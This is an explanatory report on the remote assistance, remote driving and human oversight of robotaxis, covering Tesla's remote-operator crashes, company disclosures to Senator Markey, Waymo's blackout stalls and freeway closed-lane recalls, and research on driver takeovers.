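By November 2026, Tesla had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, about five crashes in which a remote operator was driving. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in all since July 2025. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but its crash descriptions come from the company's own filings. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) covers the first three remote-operator crashes, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* summarises a later Electrek article on the other two.

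| Date and place | What the operator was trying to do | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Move a car that would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the curb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Help with navigation | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Get out of a dead-end road | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Move forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | About 0.4 mph |
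| August 2026, Austin | Pass between a utility pole and a dumpster in an alley | The dumpster | About 1 mph |

Tesla reported only property damage in the last three crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the cars in the first two crashes had no passengers, but each had a safety monitor aboard who did not prevent the crash.

The public learned of the first two crashes only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting the descriptions in its reports to NHTSA. In February, Markey had asked every company about crashes in which remote staff played a part. Tesla skipped that question in its reply of 26 March, although both crashes had already happened.

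These five crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, because Tesla doesn't publish how many times its staff have driven a car remotely or how far they drove. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is because sessions that went well don't appear in crash reports. Five crashes in 100 sessions would be alarming, while five in 50,000 would be one crash per 10,000 sessions.

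Motorhead puts the distance covered by Tesla's fully driverless cars at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Three of the five remote-driving crashes happened after the company began removing safety monitors in January, or about one per 650,000 miles. But if remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, the software drove almost all of those miles, so this rate is a poor measure of the risk when a person takes control.

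The count of five could also be too low. In two of the five reports, Tesla didn't record a remote operator in the field for the type of driver, and only the written description mentioned one.

Remote operators also get the hardest manoeuvres, because the software has usually failed by the time they take over. A fair comparison would be with a person in the driver's seat leaving the same dead end or squeezing through the same alley, who could look over her shoulder or get out and check the grass for stumps. In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, independent researcher Noah Goodall said the first two crashes raised questions about what the operators could see and how much delay they faced.

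Motorhead found no reports of a crash with a remote operator driving among the more than 2,700 that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This is expected of companies that don't use remote driving. Bad advice from their remote staff could still have contributed to a crash.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often remote staff intervene, where they work, what qualifications they need, how long signals take to arrive and how the companies keep hackers out. His office followed up by email and published the results as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report's first finding was that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars.

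In their letters, the companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their cars request remote help. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly to be informative, and that figures from different companies would mislead because there is no standard way to count requests. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Waymo tracks its requests by city and time of day, but said that publishing them would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also said that the number of requests per mile had fallen materially, but gave neither the old number nor the new one.

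May Mobility reasonably objected that comparing companies by their number of requests would make one whose cars ask for advice as a precaution look worse than one whose cars carry on and make mistakes. Waymo similarly objected that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system performs, because the cars resolve most of them without help.

In the same question, Markey also asked for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's driving plan, which would leave out requests that the car resolved by itself. Waymo declined to give that figure too. A common definition would solve most of the comparison problem, and the companies already have an industry body, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, that has published joint guidance on remote assistance.

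Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, but this would depend on the kind of help. A car is no less able to drive because it needs a person to look for a forgotten phone after every trip, but needing a person to interpret every tenth junction is a serious limitation, even if the car never crashes.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's staffing figures from February 2026 are the closest public substitute for the missing rate. They work out to about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. Waymo published them along with its weekly totals of more than 400,000 rides and four million miles.

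Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides. The time they spend helping must be lower, because they also wait for requests, check cabins and deal with collisions. If a typical request takes ten seconds, they could handle at most ten or eleven per ride. They could also be handling only one request per hundred rides and spending most of their shift waiting. The ratio of 43 vehicles per assistant is consistent with both rates.

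The ratio also overstates the number of active cars per assistant, since it includes idle ones. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars cover almost 24,000 miles an hour between them. If they average 15 mph in city traffic, about 1,600 are driving at any time on average, or 23 per assistant. If they average 20 mph, the figure is about 1,200, or 17 per assistant. These are rough estimates because Waymo hasn't published its average speed. They will also be too low for a Friday evening and too high for the middle of the night.

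Even an accurate average response time is a poor guide to how long cars will wait when many need help at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its staff are and takes cars out of service if necessary. This limits the number of requests, and Zoox also adds people to answer them.

Waymo's fleet has since grown. After Tesla released its crash descriptions in May, WIRED reported that Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles and Tesla had fewer than 100. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, there would have been about 57 vehicles per assistant, but the company had told Markey it would adjust staffing as the rate of requests changed.

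### How much the signal delay matters

Senator Edward J. Markey's questions about latency produced more figures. Those below come from the letters and from the follow-up answers that his office published.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to staff, 80 back | Not published |
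| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |

Nuro's signals may take longer than Motional's to make a round trip, even though Motional has the highest one-way figure. Motional's round trip takes 380 milliseconds, and Nuro's would take 400 if the delay is the same each way.

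Waymo claimed that network layout affects delay much more than physical distance does, and noted that its two US centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that the longer delay to the Philippines undermines this claim. The disagreement comes mostly from the difference in scale between these distances. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, too little to show in a rounded figure. The roughly 12,000 kilometres between Arizona and the Philippines add at least 60 milliseconds, more than half of the extra 100 that Waymo reported.

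The office also warned that every millisecond counts when a car in sudden danger needs guidance. That would be true of remote driving. The office cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Remote assistance is too slow for such emergencies whatever the delay, because a person needs seconds to look at the scene and answer. Tesla's silence on latency is therefore the most troubling, because its staff are the ones who drive the cars remotely.

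For the other companies, the age of the information matters more than the speed of the signal. Suppose an assistant takes four seconds to study a scene and answer. With Waymo's typical delays, her answer reaches the car about 4.3 seconds after the car sent the picture if she works in Arizona, and about 4.5 seconds after if she works in the Philippines. A pedestrian can step off the curb in either time, so the car has to check the advice against the current scene.

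### When a car follows wrong advice

The companies rely heavily on the car's own check of remote guidance. Zoox assured Senator Edward J. Markey that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote assistant had seen an outdated picture. Nuro wrote that its system is designed to override dangerous inputs, and Waymo wrote that its system is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office attributes such a promise to every company, but Tesla never stated outright in its letter that the car rejects unsafe advice. It described only limits on when an operator may take control and how fast the car may go.

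The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, according to Markey's office. Students were boarding at the time, according to the title of the NTSB's March 2026 page. Passing a bus in this situation is illegal because children may cross the road in front of it.

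The office asks, but doesn't answer, whether the assistant had a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had given her an outdated picture, and why the car followed the advice. The error could have happened because a stop sign came out while she was studying the scene, or because she misread the picture.

A driverless car can check a remote assistant's suggested path more easily than a fact about the scene, which helps explain why it may act on a wrong answer. It can compare the path with the cyclists, kerbs and vehicles that its sensors detect. But it may have requested help with the fact precisely because its sensors had left the matter uncertain. If the software can't tell whether a school bus has its stop sign out and the assistant wrongly says that the sign is in, the car may detect an empty lane and no reason to stop. A system could guard against this by keeping the car stopped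 whenever its own reading and the assistant's answer about a school bus might conflict, but the car would then wait needlessly more often.

This single case shows that a car can accept unsafe advice, but not how often that happens. Estimating the rate would require data on how many wrong answers the assistants give and what the cars do with them, but Waymo kept its incident records confidential when Markey requested details of crashes and near misses. Motional was the only company to state that its remote staff had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

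Since the car can't catch every mistake, the assistants' training and alertness also matter. Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws the certification of an assistant who makes a mistake and requires retraining before she can return. It also measures how accurately and how quickly she answers, though answering faster may make her less accurate. May Mobility gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. Aurora says it trains them to manage fatigue and lets them take time off when they are tired, but it doesn't report how their accuracy changes towards the end of a shift.

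### Whether advice is a form of driving

The companies argue that their remote assistants advise the car but don't control it, because the assistants can't turn the wheel or press the brake, the car can reject their suggestions, and it can stop safely if nobody answers. Aurora adds that since its trucks accept no remote steering or braking commands from its own staff, a hacker who broke into the assistance system couldn't use such commands either.

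The companies disagree about what the job resembles. Aurora compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's assistants answer one request and move on to the next.

Waymo also has outside support for its position. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its assistance centres and confirmed that the work met the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's definition of remote assistance. But that definition came from within the industry, in an effort led by Aurora, a member of the consortium. The audit shows that Waymo follows the industry's definition, but not whether the definition sets the right limit on what counts as assistance.

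Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that a person can do part of the driving without touching any controls. He made this argument in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, after Waymo testified at a Senate hearing in February 2026. He counts recognising the colour of a traffic light as part of driving, so if the car can't do it and a remote assistant supplies the colour, the assistant has done that part. He mentions a reported Waymo mishap that involved exactly this. He therefore thinks Waymo's statement that the car is always "in charge" of driving doesn't show that the car does all of it.

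Waymo had also called the assistant's information just one additional input. Koopman replied that the accelerator pedal has been just one input to a car's computer for decades, and that nobody doubts the person pressing it is driving. This comparison is weaker than the traffic-light example, because a driver adjusts the speed continuously and the car normally responds as directed, whereas Waymo's system can reject a suggested path.

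He also suggested that a Waymo requesting help might briefly count as a Level 2 car, meaning one where the software steers and brakes but a person must supervise it. This category also fits poorly, because a Level 2 driver watches the road throughout and can brake at any moment, while an assistant who answers a single question can do neither.

Before Waymo sent its letter to Markey, Koopman challenged the company to deny in writing that its assistants are drivers. Waymo came close in the letter by stating that it does not use remote drivers, but it did not address his main argument, which the school-bus case strengthens considerably. When the car can check a suggestion against its own sensors, the assistant only advises, as the companies say. But when she supplies a fact that the car can't establish for itself, her answer may decide what the car does, and the car's ability to reject that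 answer offers little protection.

If such answers are part of driving, the assistant's qualifications matter more. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo says it trains them on US road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to its US staff. Markey's office considers this inadequate and wants remote assistants in general to hold a US licence. A licence would show that an assistant had once passed a test on rules such as when to stop for a school bus, but not that she can spot the stop sign on a screen within a few seconds, which Waymo's own certification tests are better suited to measure.

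Koopman thinks the label matters less than whether the car and the assistant together are safe enough. Waymo has some evidence on this. It reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Remote assistance was available during those miles, so the result includes any good or harm the assistants did. However, Waymo produced the comparison itself, and a count of serious crashes leaves out incidents such as a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

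## When driverless cars need more help than staff can give, or do not ask

Remote assistance can fail even if every assistant gives good advice. Many cars may ask for help at the same moment, and each then waits much longer than usual. This happened to Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A car may also fail to detect that it needs help, and its remote staff may then hear nothing. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, apparently without detecting that anything was wrong.

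### When requests arrive too fast

Suppose a company has 70 assistants on duty, each of whom clears two requests a minute, so together they can handle 140. On a normal evening 100 requests arrive each minute and cars rarely wait. Then the traffic lights fail across half the city, and requests rise to 200 a minute. The queue grows by 60 every minute, so after five minutes 300 requests are waiting, and the last one will wait 300 ÷ 140 minutes, or a little over two.

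Two minutes is a long time to block a junction, and the delays continue after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 100 a minute, the assistants can handle only 40 more a minute than that, so they need another seven and a half minutes to clear the queue. If the surge lasts half an hour instead, 1,800 cars are waiting by the end, and the last waits almost 13 minutes. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

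Congestion makes this worse. If a crowded junction takes an assistant 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the team can handle only 93 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 107. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then request help.

The company could handle 200 requests a minute by having 100 assistants on duty, but 30 of them would have almost nothing to do for most of the year. Or it could change the software so that cars resolve three in ten of these requests themselves, which would bring the rate back to 140 a minute. A small team can normally serve thousands of cars because the cars get into difficulty at different times and for unrelated reasons, but a blackout affects them all at once.

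### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent a request for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross, a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

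City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases someone had to go and retrieve the car, and the city's emergency workers removed at least two. One or more stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

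The figure of 1,500 probably counts some cars more than once, because 1,500 separate cars would have been about half the fleet of 3,000 that Waymo reported for all its cities two months later. Even as a count of stalls, 1,500 is large, at roughly one for every five signals the cars crossed.

Waymo and the city agree that a surge in requests caused the delays, but they differ on how much harm followed and how much of it Waymo caused. In its account, Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals, and concedes only that slow responses contributed "in some cases". It does not say how many cars stalled or mention any delayed ambulance. It says it paused service to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles, although by the city's account at least three of its cars had already done so. At the hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption.

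The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its phone line for emergency workers, so a worker beside a car that was blocking an ambulance could also have to wait. City officials complained that Waymo's communication with the emergency services was slow and unreliable, and had taken almost an hour in one case. They also expect the company to obey instructions to keep its cars out of an emergency scene, which would spare the city from dealing with each car separately.

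Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, offered other possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, or the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Based on Waymo's account, a shortage of human attention is the most likely main cause, but the other explanations can't be ruled out. Smith had also seen companies manage their queues badly, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

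He noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose three cars stand in a row and the rear one asks for help first. If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, they spend time on a car that cannot move until the other two have gone. They would clear the road faster by starting with the car in front, but the software that assigns requests needs data on which cars are blocking others.

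Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency workers, which more than 25,000 had already taken. By the March hearing it had added training for the staff who answer the emergency line and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the supervisors when it would be able to respond faster, or give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published a national staffing figure the month before.

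Fewer confirmation requests mean a shorter queue, and reducing them is probably a better remedy than hiring extra staff to stand by for the next blackout. But it also removes a check, because a person used to look at some of these junctions before the car crossed, and now the car more often decides on its own. This is an improvement only if the car makes good decisions, including about when to ask for help.

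### Why a stopped car can be dangerous

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. The engineering body SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The car gets there by a minimal risk manoeuvre, which might be a slow pull-over into a parking bay or a hard stop in the middle lane.

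Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A car in a minimal risk condition may have stopped in the least bad place available, but that place may still be dangerous. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line. They found that this could be unsafe for the traffic behind.

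Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 12 metres. The driver 15 metres behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. She needs 30 metres to stop and has only 27, so she hits the car. If the first car had braked at 3 metres per second squared, she could have braked at the same rate and stopped about a metre behind it.

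A driverless car can also be a danger after it has stopped. A car stopped across a junction may be at little risk of a crash, but it can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected eleven public reports of trouble involving driverless vehicles, most of them robotaxis. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In Austin, several cars pulled over in a storm and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

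The researchers want cars to cooperate with the people around them as well as avoid hitting them. A car should recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and choose a stopping place that leaves ramps and emergency routes open. They cite a program that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, taking about 0.6 seconds to decide. The tests used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions, and smoke or rain could make the results much worse.

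If cars had obeyed officers directly during the blackout, officers would not have needed to wait for a remote assistant. But people could easily misuse a car that obeys anyone in a reflective vest. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the software should estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to give it. They also recommend better remote assistance and remote driving, though these would help less when all the cars in a city need help at once.

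Brettin and colleagues would allow companies to rely on remote help only where the vehicle can still carry out an adequate minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the connection fails, if necessary with a separate system built for that purpose. In their example, a car reaches a construction site it was not designed to handle and calls an operator, who guides it in. The connection fails halfway through, and the car's own software may not be able to stop it safely there. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. The proposed limit seems right in principle, though they illustrate it with an example rather than testing a system on roads.

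Smith has argued for four years for a minimum standard for the condition itself. Under SAE's scale, a Level 4 system handles its own failures, while a Level 3 system depends on a person who is ready to take over. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane until an assistant answers, when a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. A company could then no longer count every stop as a successful fallback.

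### Cars that drove into closed lanes

None of these proposals for improving how a car stops would help if the car does not detect that it should stop. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. These dates and numbers come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

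Waymo said in the filing that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding some other hazard, or both. In each case the software had a plan that it rated acceptable, so it would not necessarily have registered the uncertainty that triggers a request for help.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May. He told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that the car sped up despite signs, flashing lights and police ahead, and that he thought they were going to die. The passengers recognised the danger before the software did, but they were not driving. The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

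In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to fix a software fault, which it did by updating the program without bringing the cars to a garage. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but the problem returned in the autumn.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
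|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in Bay Area construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then issued the June recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo made a change on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes |
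| 9 November | Three cars in lanes closed with cones | California barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide |

The autumn figures come from Waymo's November recall filing, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo said none of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

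On 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break in San Francisco. In a traffic break, as Hogan describes it in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, often so that someone can clear the road ahead. Hogan was confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo kept trying to get past. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

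Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that the car stopped at the officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an instruction once the person who gave it was out of view. The company finished updating the software to fix this on 6 November.

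Even a car that detects a hazard may respond too weakly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled vehicles in May because, on faster roads, they might slow but not stop when they detected a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. Better sensors alone would not fix this, because the fault was in how the cars responded.

### Whether remote staff were involved

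It is not publicly known whether remote staff played any part in the freeway incidents. The June filing, California's public statements and the press accounts of the November recall do not show whether any of the cars requested help or received advice from an assistant. If the cars sent no requests, the assistants may not have known about the incidents.

The June remedy included changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This suggests that staff could previously do less than Waymo wanted for a car already inside one. The change is not evidence that staff had helped to send any car there.

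Remote staff could hardly have prevented the entry anyway. If an assistant takes ten seconds to answer, the car travels 290 metres at 65 mph, or 112 metres at 25 mph. Slowing down whenever there may be a construction zone therefore gives the software and the assistant more time, but the software must first detect that there may be one.

### A restriction on the whole fleet

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway ban to the two permits Waymo needs, one to carry passengers without a driver and one to test driverless cars, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called Waymo cars' repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the zones contained workers and equipment.

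A remote assistant can advise one car about one obstacle, but the permit restriction changed what every driverless Waymo in the state was allowed to do, including cars that had never made the mistake. It did not depend on anyone detecting the next closed lane in time. In Baum and Laux's terms, it is oversight in advance, much as a trading halt stops everyone without anyone examining each order.

The restriction was also slow, coming six days after three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. Three more cars entered closed lanes in the meantime. A regulator needs time to learn of an incident, establish what happened and decide what to do, so a restriction can protect later road crews but not the first.

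Waymo chose to take its cars off freeways in May. Under California's November restriction, the DMV decides whether freeway trips can resume, and the company must first show that its corrections work. The department has good reason to want proof because, as it told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the November incidents came after the restrictions and changes that had followed the incidents of 18 May.

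California's order applies only within the state, where Waymo is based. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company also voluntarily suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

A ban on a whole type of road stops thousands of uneventful trips to prevent a few dangerous ones. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that the ban may change routes and make rides longer and more expensive. The displaced trips go through city streets with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so some risk probably moves with them. Still, until Waymo can reliably identify closed lanes, nobody can set a narrower limit with much confidence.

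As of 30 November, the driverless cars were still off the freeways, which was the only fix in place for closed lanes. Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash less often than human drivers. According to an opinion article in Streetsblog USA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. These figures don't conflict, since they count different kinds of crash, but only the institute's is independent of Waymo.

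Total crashes can rise while crashes per mile fall. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. In the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, crashes per million miles were falling. If the rate fell in Los Angeles too, the cars there must have driven more than three times as far as in the year before.

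The freeway incidents are rare by the same measure. If Waymo's fleet drove four million miles a week, as the company reported in February, it would have covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. It had eleven closed-lane incidents in that time, or about one per two million miles. The rate per freeway mile is higher, because most of those miles may have been on city streets. There is no comparable figure for people who drive into closed lanes.

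The incidents also came in clusters. All 13 in the spring happened on three dates. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, whereas every car with the same software may misread the same row of cones. A road crew could face several incidents in one night, which an average over millions of miles does not show.

None of the eleven incidents led to a collision, but eleven cases are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each incident had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The true risk may be far lower.

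These eleven incidents, like the school-bus violation, do not count towards Waymo's crash rate. Neither does a stalled car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes, even if the patient dies. NHTSA warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Streetsblog USA, and later that month said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. In November it began examining whether an earlier software update had failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

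A city would need to know how often driverless cars block roads, and for how long, to judge the obstruction they cause as well as their crashes. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic during the blackout.

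## Watching a car drive itself and taking over

The couple whose Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone could not take over, but many automated cars still have a driver who can. The driver needs no network connection, and if she is watching the road she can begin to brake in about a second. If she is looking at her phone, she may need ten seconds or more, and a car on a motorway covers 300 metres in that time.

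### Who is responsible for the driving

With driver assistance, or Level 2, the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. She has to watch the road constantly and is responsible for anything the software misses. Despite its name, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" works this way in privately owned cars.

With conditional automation, or Level 3, the driver may look away from the road, for example to watch a film. While the system is engaged, it does all the driving and has to avoid hazards itself, a distinction the NTSB draws in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driver must take over when the car sounds a takeover request. Mercedes-Benz has offered a Level 3 system for some motorway driving in Germany, California and Nevada. The system gives drivers ten seconds to respond, as Liang, Calvert and van Lint note in *Adaptive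 Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025).

A safety driver is an employee who sits behind the wheel of a test car or robotaxi to catch the software's mistakes. The software is supposed to do all the driving, but the company doesn't yet trust it to drive alone. Waymo went back to using safety drivers for its freeway tests in November 2026. The employer decides how long a safety driver works, what else she has to do and whether anyone checks that she is watching.

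Tesla calls its San Francisco Bay Area service a robotaxi service, but the state treats it as a chauffeur service whose drivers use Full Self-Driving, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026). The person at the wheel may look like a safety driver to passengers, but is therefore the driver, with the same duty to supervise as a private owner. In February 2026 Tesla held only a permit to test with someone in the driver's seat, and had applied for no other. It had recorded no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, so the state's test data don't show how often its drivers take over.

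In autumn 2026 all of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety drivers, according to the newsletter Understanding Robots. Its author rode in one and found the trip basically flawless, but gave this little weight because a person was ready to correct any mistake. A good safety record with a driver aboard depends on both the software and the driver, so it doesn't show how well the software would do alone.

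Tesla runs some cars in Texas and Florida with nobody inside supervising. Its two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who saw a crash coming could not take over. AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that Cybercabs are already part of the robotaxi service in some US cities and that Tesla began selling them to selected customers in November.

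### What a takeover involves

Suppose a driver is reading messages in a Level 3 car when it beeps and displays a request to take over. She looks up and has to work out why the car made the request and where the other vehicles are, because she hasn't been watching them. She then puts her hands on the wheel and a foot on the brake, and has to steer or brake well enough to avoid whatever is ahead.

These steps overlap, and her hands may reach the wheel before she understands the scene. Researchers therefore usually measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. This input shows only that she has started to drive. In two simulator experiments, drivers' steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to settle after a takeover, and their heart rates took longer.

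Liang and colleagues call the time between the request and the potential collision the time budget. Suppose it is 7 seconds, and the driver makes her first deliberate input after 2.5 seconds. This leaves her a buffer of 4.5 seconds. If she takes 3 seconds to change lanes, she has 1.5 seconds to spare. If she had needed 5 seconds to respond, she would have had only 2 seconds left, which is too short for the lane change.

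They tested this with 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task, tracking the position of a blue box on a screen. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver had to stop the task, move into the left lane, pass the crash and return to the right. Each driver did this nine times, with different amounts of traffic and easier or harder versions of the task.

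In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They also felt that they had less time, although they always had seven seconds' warning. The memory task affected how close they came to a collision but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered, so how smoothly a driver brakes and steers is a poor guide to how much danger she is in.

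Drivers did best when they had about five to six seconds left after taking over. A seven-second warning leaves that much time only if they respond within one or two seconds. Someone who takes three seconds would need eight or nine seconds' warning, and probably more outside the laboratory. The volunteers had practised for ten minutes, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting. A driver who has spent an hour watching films will be less prepared.

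Takeover times vary widely. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, where times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In a separate collection of 520 takeovers, they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The manufacturers' cases probably came mostly from paid test drivers who were already watching the road, which would explain why none was slow.

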